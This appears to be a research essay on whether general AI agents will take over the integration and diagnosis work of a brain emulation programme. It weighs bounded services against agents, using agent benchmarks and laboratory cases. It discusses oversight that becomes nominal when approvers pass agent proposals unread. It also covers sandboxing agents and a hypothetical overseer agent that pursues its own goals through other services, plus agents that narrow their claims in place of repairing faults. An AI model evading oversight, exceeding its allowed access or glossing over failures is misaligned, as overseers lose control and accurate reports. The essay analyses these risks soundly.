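Gwern argues that agents will be better than tools at both understanding the world and acting on it. An agent can always give advice instead of acting, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as a tool. Acting also lets it choose which data to collect, and well-chosen data can be far more informative than a random sample.

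The gain can be very large. Suppose a team wants to find the depth in the cortex at which a certain kind of connection disappears, to within a thousandth of the cortex's thickness. If each measurement gives a clear yes or no, measuring at random depths takes roughly 1,000 measurements. Repeatedly testing the middle of the range that still contains the boundary takes ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. For an allowed error ε, the number of measurements grows in proportion to 1/ε with random sampling and to log(1/ε) with halving. Real neurons are noisier and seldom have one clean boundary, so the saving would usually be smaller.

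This advantage comes from choosing each measurement based on the last one, and a service can do that too. It could recommend the next depth, then wait for a technician to approve it and make the measurement. If each measurement takes a week and each approval an hour, approval adds only ten hours to ten weeks of measurements. Acting without approval matters much more when an experiment requires thousands of quick choices, as in keeping a microscope in focus, but a narrow tool can do that job.

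A more serious doubt is whether an agent would get enough practice. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra summarises Narayanan's idea that self-driving cars and similar systems have to encounter failures in the real world before they can learn from them. Developers must wait for those failures to occur, and users may not want to have systems tested on them. A brain emulation programme might fully explain only a few failures a year. Simulated circuits with planted faults could provide thousands, but only of kinds that somebody had thought of. An agent that practised on them might become excellent at finding false merges, for example, but never consider that a receptor had not been stained.

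People have had little practice with such faults either. An agent trained on much of the neuroscience literature might suggest the receptor sooner than a specialist in image alignment would. But it would be hard to tell whether the agent was right, since a wrong diagnosis can still improve the model's score. "Well enough" therefore depends partly on how good the programme's tests are. Better tests would also help people, and might reduce the agent's lead.

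### Could bounded services do as well?

The argument depends most on this premise. Ngo accepts that services will probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AI. He objects that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

He gives several reasons for the second half. Many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. People would also have to understand what each service does and what passes between services. Systems that learn their own internal divisions have often done better than systems whose divisions people designed. Finally, services for different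 tasks may need many of the same abilities, in which case a single system that has them all and can learn new tasks quickly would be more efficient.

Someone would also have to build a service that combines the others. Ngo thought this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to carry complicated plans through to the end. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well, and that the two of them would then disagree about how well the divided version could compete. Shah agreed that this was the central question. He expected services to come first but, in a passage that Hanson quotes, expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

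Hanson, who has written a book about a future society of brain emulations, is more sympathetic to Drexler. He compares the prediction that one AI will absorb all tasks with the Marxist prediction that a few giant firms would absorb whole industries. He says most scholars no longer expect that in an unregulated economy. Firms tend to do a job themselves when it needs close coordination with their main decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract for an outside supplier. Otherwise they tend to buy it from someone else, and smaller firms are more efficient. He calls a service lumpy if it covers many tasks that are done much less efficiently when separated. He also thinks critics exaggerate how little structure modern AI systems have, and expects systems with a broader scope to need more of it.

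Hanson's test gives different results for different parts of a brain emulation programme. A team can specify segmentation quite well, with a price per cubic millimetre and a maximum error rate, so it could buy the work from an outside service. Finding out why the model fails when the mouse runs is much harder to put in a contract, because nobody knows in advance what the answer will involve or how long it will take to find. Such diagnosis is also closely tied to the choice of the next experiment. Economic reasoning therefore favours Drexler's view on the individual stages but gives some support to Ngo's on diagnosis.

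The order in which services appear also matters. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, criticised Drexler for leaving this out. He thought many services that reduce risk would need general reasoning, while many that increase it could be narrow technical problem-solvers and would probably come earlier. Brain emulation could have a similar problem, because tools for tracing and staining need little general reasoning, whereas a fault-finder has to combine optics, chemistry, neuroscience and statistics. If the fault-finder arrives only when general agents do, a programme won't have years of help from a bounded fault-finder before it has to decide whether to use an agent.

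Even so, Drexler argues that developers can limit a system's task without limiting what it knows about the world. The one-day fault-finder from the mouse circuit example would be such a system. It would avoid much of the difficulty that Ngo describes, because one system would do the whole diagnosis instead of several services sharing it.

Stopping every day would slow a long investigation, because each day's service would have to read what the previous ones had found, as scientists do with laboratory notebooks. If that took an hour out of every 24, about 4% of the time would be lost. The greater risk is that the notes leave out a half-formed suspicion that would have led to the cause, and the team loses months. Developers could measure the difference by giving the same model the same planted faults, once as a long-running agent and once as a series of one-day services. If the two did about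 equally well, the premise would be false for those faults.

### Would programmes act on the difference?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects strong pressure to hand decisions over to AI. His *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023) suggests that once AI outperforms people at nearly all jobs, companies run by AI could operate much faster than those run by people. People would then have an economic incentive to let AI run institutions, even if the AI did basically what they intended. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the use of agents, but thinks the pressure will remain.

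Unlike a trading firm, however, a brain emulation laboratory has few direct rivals and depends on funders who can insist on human supervision. An agent can apply for approval of animal experiments, but people generally have to grant it. The laboratory's senior scientists have spent careers earning the right to choose the experiments, so Drexler's prediction that leaders will keep their authority seems quite plausible for them. These are probably the best reasons to expect a programme to reject an agent that would make it somewhat faster. An agent that would save decades would be harder to reject, especially for people who want emulation to arrive before human-level AI.

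The work could also pass to AI without anyone deciding that it should. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings. People who stop practising a skill also lose the ability to check the machine, as do drivers who always follow satellite navigation.

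Chess players could see when their own choices had become a handicap because every game had a result. A brain emulation programme gets clear results much less often, so it could mistakenly keep people in a job that AI does better, or mistakenly hand the job over because the AI's reports look convincing. The second mistake seems more likely if the programme measures speed every week but rarely checks the accuracy of its diagnoses.

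### Four arrangements

A programme's organisation chart may not reveal who does the integration. The table shows who performs each layer under four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Technical layer | Diagnostic layer | Directive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow scheduler | Software, by rules that people wrote | People | People |
| Planner that offers a menu | Mostly software | The planner proposes causes and people judge them | People choose from the planner's options |
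| Agent that reroutes tools and orders experiments | Agent | Agent | Agent, within limits that people set |
| Person who approves everything unread | AI | AI | A person on paper, AI in practice |

A fixed scheduler runs each tool when its input is ready. In the mouse circuit example, it would send the images to segmentation, pass the traced cells to the modelling software and report that the model had failed its test. It might also repeat a step that had crashed. It couldn't decide to check the running log, because nobody had written a rule for that. A scheduler can save a lot of time, but it doesn't diagnose failures.

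A planner that offers a list of options does part of the diagnosis. It might suggest checking the doubtful merges for a day, measuring synapses in fresh tissue for a month, or staining and mapping another mouse for half a year. People still choose, but the options cover only the causes that the planner considered. If the missing receptor isn't among them, people may never think of it. The programme can reduce this risk by asking two different planners, or by having scientists write down their own ideas before they see the list. Having a planner offer options is the arrangement closest to Drexler's proposal, and the planner remains a service as long as it returns its options and stops.

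An agent that reroutes tools and orders experiments takes over all three layers. It could detect that the failures cluster when the mouse runs, switch to a different labelling method and schedule the next animal. People would still set the goal and the budget, monitor the work and be able to stop it, but they would no longer take part in it. Of the four arrangements, only this one openly passes integration to a general agent.

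If a person approves an agent's proposals without reading them, the agent is still effectively doing the work. When an agent submits 200 proposals a week, one person working 40 hours has 12 minutes for each, including those whose evidence would take half a day to check. Gwern cites signs that operational pressure may similarly be leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve actions with little scrutiny. The approval step still adds some delay, so the programme has a reason to drop it later.

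Shah's quick check therefore gives a person real control only if they have the time and knowledge to recognise a bad proposal. A programme could test this by slipping in a few proposals with known faults, such as an experiment that omits the labels it needs. If the approver passes all of them, the programme should count the system as an agent with full authority, whatever the system's official role.

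### Does the plan depend on general AI?

If narrow tools save decades only when general agents do the integration, the plan to develop brain emulation before human-level AI is close to circular, because emulation would depend on the kind of technology it was meant to precede.

An agent could do integration with little authority. The programme could let it read all the data but not spend money, order animals or connect to the internet, and could shut it down at the end of each task. Its abilities might be limited too, since finding a false merge doesn't require skill at deceiving people or breaking into computers. A laboratory might be able to use such an agent quite safely long before anyone built an AI that people couldn't control, and an emulation might still arrive in time to help with the more dangerous systems.

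This reply is reasonable, but it only works if capable agents arrive long enough before dangerous AI. The earlier 45-year programme still took 12.6 years when its tools and integration were both ten times faster, and most of that time was physical waiting. If the programme started only when capable agents became available, dangerous AI would have to be at least 12.6 years away at that point. The interval could be shorter if the programme had already collected most of its data, which is a reason to start the slow experiments early, whether humans or agents do the integration later.

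Avoiding agents doesn't completely remove the circularity. A set of services that could take on any task would itself be general AI by Drexler's definition. A brain emulation programme needs far less, since its services only have to cover its own stages and the faults that arise between them. But if finding faults in brain models requires general reasoning, the programme would still have to wait for something close to general AI, even if that AI were safer than an agent.

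Handing a brain emulation programme to general agents also raises a dilemma about trust. If people know how to make agents safe enough to run the programme, they may have less need of emulations to make AI safe. If they don't, handing it over creates some of the danger they wanted to avoid. The plan fits best in a middle period, when people can safely supervise the agents they have but don't know how to control the next ones.

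That period may be short, because finding out why a brain model fails is similar to finding out why an artificial neural network fails. AI developers could use the same agents to speed up their own research. A brain emulation programme can restrict its own agent, but it cannot control how an AI company uses the same model.

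## What experiments show about agents doing the integration

The argument that integration will pass to general agents depends on two claims: that an agent can do the work well enough, and that bounded services can't do it nearly as well. No one has tested either claim on a whole brain emulation programme. Researchers have tested AI systems on single stages of the work, on chains of neuroscience software and on research questions that take people months. The systems did much better when they had a score to aim at.

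### Predicting a zebrafish's brain activity

ERA, a Google system that writes scientific software, can already do part of the modelling stage. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A user gives ERA a task, some data and a program that scores any attempt. A language model writes code for the task, and ERA runs the code and records the score. ERA then picks an earlier attempt for the model to rewrite. It usually picks a high-scoring one but sometimes goes back to a neglected one, so it is less likely to get stuck on one idea. Scores tend to level off after 300 to 1,000 attempts.

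On ZAPBench, the public benchmark of zebrafish brain activity, each program received four time steps of activity from 71,721 neurons and had to predict the next 32. ERA's best program beat all methods previously tested on the benchmark, except at predicting one step ahead. A second search, aimed only at one-step predictions, found a program that beat them there too. The best earlier method took 36 hours to train on 16 powerful graphics processors, whereas ERA's programs took less than two hours on one weaker processor.

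ERA is a service in Drexler's sense because it returns its best program and stops. It also leaves some integration to its user. Aygün and colleagues say that inventing a score for a new scientific problem takes expertise and creativity, and that the user has to revise the score when the search doesn't reach the real goal.

A second Google experiment shows what can go wrong with a score. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, used the same search method on a simulated zebrafish, so they knew the true circuit. The fish watched moving patterns, and the search had to predict the activity of 36 groups of neurons. The researchers used three kinds of pattern for training and kept a fourth for testing.

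The best program beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten on familiar patterns but did badly on the fourth, unfamiliar one. It had made little use of the real connections from one layer of neurons to the next and had relied on nonexistent connections within the second layer. Lueckmann and colleagues then gave the search a wiring diagram that listed which connections existed but not how strong they were. The best program from the new search had connection errors more than 30 times smaller and did much better on the fourth pattern.

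In another test, removing the visual input from the true circuit made it predict the fish's activity worse than a trivial model that assumed each neuron would stay at its recent average. Selecting the model with the best score would have ruled out the correct one because the data lacked one input. The unstained receptor in the mouse circuit example could have the same effect.

The wiring diagram's success is good news for brain emulation, since it suggests that combining a connectome with recordings can help a great deal even without measured synapse strengths. But people found the fault and thought of the remedy, and they could confirm both only because they had the right answer, which a team working with a real fish wouldn't have.

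### Language models as proofreaders

An agent in charge of integration would sometimes have to decide whether a traced neuron is correct. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested general language models on this task with pictures of neurons from the FlyWire and MICrONS datasets. The models had to judge whether two pieces belonged to the same neuron (a split error) or whether one piece wrongly joined two neurons (a merge error). The table compares the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, with trained students and with a small image-recognition network adapted to each task. Guessing would score 50%.

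| Task | o4-mini | Specialised network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split errors, fly | 75% | 72% | 84% |
| Split errors, mouse | 79% | 67% | 90% |
| Merge errors, fly | 63% | 77% | 74% |
| Merge errors, mouse | 62% | 80% | 80% |

The human figures are uncertain by around ten percentage points because the students judged only about 50 examples of each kind. Still, o4-mini was clearly weak on merge errors, the kind that caused the failure in the mouse circuit example.

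The model improved on split errors after people studied its mistakes. In its written explanations, it often treated a large gap between two pieces as ruling out a join, but missing slices commonly cause such gaps. Brown and colleagues wrote seven rules of thumb to correct errors like this, and accuracy rose from 63% to 75% on the fly data and from 68% to 79% on the mouse data. People had to explain to the model how the slicing stage affects the tracing stage, which is a small piece of integration.

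Newer tests also leave room for specialised tools. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) covers 19 downloadable models and two closed ones. Without examples to learn from, most of the downloadable models did no better than chance, and many gave the same answer every time. The closed models beat chance at proofreading neurons. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released 716,485 expert decisions from four species and trained one specialised network on them.

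An agent doesn't need to proofread well if it can call a tool that does. FlyWire took about three million edits, so a 1% error rate would mean 30,000 wrong ones, and scientists would want the most accurate tool available. But an agent that can't judge the images itself has to rely on the tool's confidence, and in the mouse example the merge that mattered couldn't be identified that way.

### A fly pipeline with seven stages

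The most relevant experiment, *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on a whole chain of neuroscience analysis. The data came from experiments in which a camera filmed flies while light activated chosen neurons in them. The software has to track each fly, put the tracks on a common scale, locate 21 points on each body, compute features of movement, detect walking, divide each leg's motion into steps, and test whether the light changed the steps. A scientist might need hours to write the code for one stage and months for another.

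The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They attempted each stage separately, three times per stage, and then tried to build the whole pipeline. To pass, they generally had to come close to the results of the scientists' own software. They did several stages reliably when tried separately, but no agent passed body tracking. In 12 attempts at the whole pipeline, no agent passed the final statistical test.

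Horstmann and colleagues then replaced some of the agents' intermediate results with correct ones. The table gives average scores on the final stage, where 1 is a pass.

| What the agent worked from | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Final stage as a separate task | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Its own results from all earlier stages | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| The same, but with correct body tracking | 0.53 | 0.33 |
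| Correct results from all earlier stages | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Supplying correct body tracking barely helped, so that stage wasn't the only problem. Supplying correct results from every earlier stage helped a lot, which suggests that most of the damage came from errors that accumulated across those stages.

Some stages also got worse for reasons other than bad inputs. Claude Code's average score for locating body points fell from 1.38 to 0.70 when the task was part of the whole pipeline, even though Horstmann and colleagues scored that stage independently of earlier stages. Agents trained networks for less time and skipped steps they had included when they had only one stage to do. Nearly half of the model files they submitted for two of the stages broke the required format, even though the instructions were the same as before. These format errors were a failure in the technical layer, which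 should be the easiest part of integration to automate.

The agents were poor at diagnosing errors when they had no score. For body tracking, they had no correct answers to check against, so they drew their results over the video, as a scientist would. They often missed obvious errors or dismissed them, and in four of eight runs they submitted a version worse than their first. When the same agents had labelled examples and a score for locating body points, every run with more than one attempt improved, and nine of 11 ended with their best version.

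The study covers one pipeline and a few runs, and both companies have since released stronger models. Preparing the tests also exposed bugs in the scientists' software that peer review had missed, so the human standard was imperfect. But the contrast between stages with and without a score probably matters for brain emulation, where many faults have no score of their own.

Other results are mixed. *NS-Copilot* (2026) presents a group of agents that choose among existing neuroscience models, write code to run them and combine the results. Its developers report that it beat strong alternatives over eight trials per task. This is useful technical integration, but the tasks involve analysing brain recordings, and the developers tested their own system. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, agents received nearly raw data from studies of individual cells and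 had to recover a scientific conclusion without being told which methods to use. The best systems succeeded in 16 of 63 runs, or about 25%. LatchBio is also a company reporting on its own benchmark, but its result seems more relevant to diagnosing faults in a brain emulation, where the team would also have to work out which methods to use.

### Six days on an open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing the directive layer. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question from each of two unpublished papers about AI. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credit for computing, and internet access. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

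The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, although the engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas.

The agents had trouble deciding what to do next. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

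AI reviewers also criticised the agents' drafts. They pointed out many of the same faults as the human authors did, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In the mouse circuit example, an agent responding this way would report that the model works less well when the mouse runs, instead of staining for another receptor.

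Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, so the failures weren't due to Opus 4.8 alone. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, which matters if people are going to rely on an agent's account of its own work.

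### How long a task can agents handle?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares agents by how long a task they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, which it calls the agent's 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) lists a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models that failed the fly pipeline, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but described the figures as not robust.

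Integration work can last much longer than 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of these horizons at roughly four months. If that rate continued, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 160 hours (a working month) in about 13 months and to 1,000 hours (about half a working year) in about two years. This is only an extrapolation, and METR would need longer tasks to check it.

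The comparison also depends on whether laboratory time counts as work. In the earlier example of a new mouse, six months of laboratory work needed only two weeks of thinking, or 80 hours, which is five times the 16-hour figure. An agent would still have to keep track of its suspicions and partial results for the six months, and METR's tasks don't test that.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a step in a scientific programme. If an agent were equally likely to fail at any point in a task, one that completed 16-hour tasks half the time would reach 80% success only on tasks of about five hours or less, and 98% only on tasks of 28 minutes or less.

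### Forty hand-offs

Suppose a programme needs 40 hand-offs to go right, which is between four and five passes through the nine direct links in the mouse circuit. If each succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, all 40 succeed in 0.98⁴⁰ of runs, or about 45%. A check that catches and repairs half of the failures cuts the failure rate to 1% and raises the share of clean runs to 67%. For *n* hand-offs with a failure rate *f*, and checks that catch and repair a share *c* of the failures, the chance of a clean run is:

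[1 − *f*(1 − *c*)]^*n*

To get clean runs 90% of the time in this example, the checks would have to catch and repair about 87% of the failures. Several weaker checks could do this together, but only if they miss different faults.

| Checks at each hand-off | Clean runs if each check catches half of what the others miss | Clean runs if all checks miss the same half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
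| One | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 82% | 67% |
| Three | 90% | 67% |

The case in the last column is a real possibility if copies of one model do all the checking. The AI reviewers of scientific papers described earlier repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did. Extra checks also take time. A check that wrongly flags 5% of good hand-offs produces about two false alarms per run, which someone has to investigate.

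Without correct answers, a programme can't directly count the failures that its checks missed, but it can estimate the number if two checkers work independently. Suppose one finds 20 faults and the other finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second checker found half of the faults that the first did, so it probably finds about half of all faults. Its 15 faults therefore suggest a total of about 30. Together the checkers have found 25, which leaves about five. But if the checkers are similar and 14 faults are found by both, the same method gives a total of about 21. Together they have found 21, so the programme would conclude that almost no faults were left, however many both checkers had missed.

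The calculations of clean runs may be too optimistic because they keep the failure rate fixed. In the fly pipeline, agents did worse on individual stages when they had to build the whole pipeline. Kirgis and colleagues' agents show why *c* has to include repair. If a check finds 80% of failures but the agent properly repairs only half of those, *c* is 0.4.

In other respects the calculations are too pessimistic. Some failures do little damage, and a programme that notices a failed run can often repeat the computer-based parts easily. Failures may also cluster. In the extreme case where all 40 hand-offs fail or succeed together, 98% of runs are clean, although repeating a failed run won't help if the shared cause remains. People make mistakes at hand-offs too. Nobody has measured the failure rate for people or agents in a brain emulation programme, and the 98% success rate per hand-off is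 only an example.

### One agent, several agents or a fixed workflow

A programme could divide the work among several agents, or make each do a fixed part, instead of giving it all to one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 arrangements given equal amounts of computing. Teams without a central coordinator did 9.2% better than a single agent at finding information on the web, where they could search in parallel. On planning tasks, where each step limits what can come next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also lost efficiency on tasks with many tools, and extra agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

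Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) reviews studies in which coordinated teams did worse than the same models working alone on an equal budget. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which compares six multi-agent workflows on ten benchmarks, cites earlier systems in which a single controller with tools was already competitive.

Diagnosing a failed brain model resembles both kinds of task. Checking 20 doubtful merges is a parallel search, so several agents might do it well. Deciding what the results mean and which test to run next is more like planning. This somewhat supports Richard Ngo's view that a unified agent would outperform a collection of services, at least for the central part of the diagnosis.

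But a team of agents isn't the same as a set of bounded services. Comparisons at equal budgets also show only how best to use a fixed amount of computing. A programme with more computing might let each of several agents work as long as a single one would have. The benchmarks may also be unsuitable, because brain emulation naturally requires different skills and its results depend on how the parts combine. According to *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow*, the field lacks tests with tasks of that kind.

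The fly pipeline is the better evidence for bounded services. Agents did better when people gave them one stage at a time than when they had to manage all seven. An agent building the whole pipeline did no better on the final test with written instructions for every stage than with only the overall goal. Giving a single job to a fresh agent therefore seems to help in a way that a good plan doesn't.

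Even so, the agents working on separate stages had an easier task. People had already divided the pipeline, using methods that fly researchers developed over decades, and each agent could start from sound inputs. A fairer comparison would give seven fresh agents one stage each and make them work from one another's output. If that chain passed the final test while a single agent failed, the result would be strong evidence that bounded services can do the technical layer. It would be weaker evidence about diagnosis, since a fault like the missing receptor doesn't belong to any one stage.

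### What these experiments leave out

All of these tests took place on computers, although a few laboratories now let agents run real equipment. The zebrafish and fly experiments used existing recordings or simulations, and an agent that made a mistake could run its code again. In a brain emulation programme, mapping destroys the tissue, so an agent that orders the wrong stain may make that animal's brain unusable.

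Feedback also came quickly. ERA's search works because it can score hundreds of attempts. If every attempt needed a new mouse and took six months, 300 attempts in a row would take 150 years. An agent would have to choose a handful of experiments well, which people also find hard. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this badly, even though they had computing to spare. None of the studies gave human teams the same integration task under the same deadline, so we can't tell from them whether an agent would do better or worse than the people it might replace.

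In every test, people chose the question. Even Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which had the most freedom, only had to decide how to answer it. In the zebrafish work, Lueckmann and colleagues concluded from their simulation that researchers should change what ZAPBench measures. They want models to receive the activity of the fish's sensory neurons and predict that of neurons further along, with the connectome as a guide, and researchers to judge the models mainly on unfamiliar stimuli. An agent trying to improve its score on the existing benchmark would have had no reason to suggest this.

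## Who does the integration in working laboratories

A laboratory may keep people in a job that an agent could do, or hand the job over before the agent is ready. Biology laboratories and AI companies seem to have gone further in using agents than brain researchers have, and their experience gives some idea of what a brain emulation programme might do.

### Brain research

In the brain projects described earlier, people chose the questions and worked out what had gone wrong. Lueckmann and colleagues at Google diagnosed the fault in their zebrafish model and chose the remedy themselves. At Eon Systems, five people decided how the virtual fly's brain should drive its body. The Allen Institute did most of its imaging for MICrONS before capable agents existed. Schons bases his hopes for a mouse connectome partly on E11 Bio's barcodes and Google's PATHFINDER, two narrow tools for tracing neurons.

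None of these projects is known to have handed its direction to an agent. That is fairly weak evidence, because papers describe methods and results and seldom record who suggested the next experiment. Coding agents may already do a lot of the technical integration at any of these organisations without outsiders knowing.

AI has a large role in Stanford University's new Digital Brain Project because the project aims to produce an AI model, but the team could build that model without letting an agent run anything. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the university announced the project on 2 November and that private donors are paying for it. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train the model on them.

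The result wouldn't be an emulation as defined here, because the scanners measure blood flow and magnetic fields, which reflect the combined activity of many neurons. Such scans also reveal little about wiring. Schons gives the example of researchers at Fudan University in China, who simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 by extrapolating the connections from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells.

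An agent also couldn't speed up Stanford's scanning much. Collecting 14,000 hours of scans in five years takes about 54 hours a week, however quickly anyone analyses the results. An agent would shorten the scanning only if it could show that fewer scans were enough.

Brain researchers may also be doing little integration that agents could take over. Schons notes that the work is scattered across academic laboratories. An agent can't trace a fault from a failed model back to the staining if different laboratories hold the model and the staining records and nobody has combined them.

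### GPT-5 in a protein laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, runs an automated laboratory that carries out experiments to order. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Ginkgo and OpenAI connected the laboratory to GPT-5 to find a cheaper way of making protein outside living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, analysed and interpreted the results, and proposed new hypotheses. According to R&D World, Ginkgo's machines dispensed the liquids, incubated the mixtures and measured their fluorescence. The two companies set the goal and used a green fluorescent protein, a standard test in the field.

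The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months with little human intervention. The ingredients for a gram of the protein ended up costing $422, 40% less than the previous best of $698 that SynBioBeta reports. Each litre of the mixture also produced 27% more protein. Both gains are relative to earlier published work, so measuring how much came from GPT-5's decisions would require giving human scientists the same machines and the same six months.

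OpenAI's reason for the change was speed. It wrote in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that autonomous laboratories are built to remove that bottleneck. Gwern predicted that people would leave the loop for this reason. One of Ginkgo's founders gave a second reason, that cheaper ingredients let scientists collect more data for the same money.

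The companies did the technical layer of integration by connecting the model to the laboratory. GPT-5 did the other two layers, interpreting the results and choosing the next experiments, within the goal the companies had set. But conditions were unusually favourable because the system ran about 200 experiments a day, each with a measurable result, and a bad choice wasted only some ingredients. In the earlier mouse example, a single experiment would take the whole six months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the project's limitations "significant" even for protein work.

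Anthropic has also opened a biology laboratory near San Francisco. The company is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots there with little human involvement, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

### A disputed enzyme

Anthropic's biologists gave their agents a much vaguer task than the one at Ginkgo. They asked Claude to search a large database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes what followed. The company said that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, selected 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme.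 The pattern resembled one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes.

Anthropic announced the find on 23 September 2026 and said its scientists had given "only high-level direction". The scientists chose the subject and carried out the laboratory experiments, and the agents decided which enzymes deserved attention. Nobody yet knows what the new system does or whether it could edit genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota described the results as preliminary.

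Anthropic reported a gain in time, saying that an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. But 950 agents running for 21 hours would use about 20,000 agent-hours, as many hours as a person works in ten years. So an hour of agent time doesn't replace an hour of a scientist's time, at least in a broad search like this one.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not published their findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained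 Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

Even if Mestre's group found the enzymes first, Claude didn't necessarily learn about them from the group. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reported in October that there was no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work. The dispute still affects how much credit the agents deserve, because if Claude had help from Mestre's data, people had already done the most difficult part. Without that help, an agent noticed something that might have taken a person months to find.

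A brain emulation programme could have the same problem. Suppose its scientists discuss a failing model with a commercial AI system for two years, and a later version of the system identifies a receptor missing from the model. The scientists might not be able to tell whether the system had worked out the answer or learned it from their notes. A better test would use a newly planted fault that nobody had discussed with any AI system.

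The Insider reports that since the dispute, Mestre has been winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' AI models. Secrecy may therefore affect which agent a laboratory uses more than whether it uses one, although some laboratories might prefer a model they can run on their own computers.

### Research at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have probably handed over the most research work to agents, because their experiments run on computers and they build the agents themselves. Drexler argued that people could leave the research loop in basic AI research, so if he is right, these companies should be among the first places where that happens.

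In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. Raj explains the levels in *AI is now building AI*. At level 0 a person works without AI. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no person involved.

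Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Most of the increase came after March, when the figure was 1%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so about two-thirds was at level 3, with people still directing it closely. None was at level 5, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as a system that would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and deploy a solution.

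Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The boundary between collaborating and leading is a matter of judgement, and two-thirds of the work is just below it, so moving a tenth of that work up by mistake would add six or seven percentage points to the share that Claude leads. The index also measures a share of the work, which can differ from the share of important decisions. For example, an agent could write most of the code for a project that a person took five minutes to choose.

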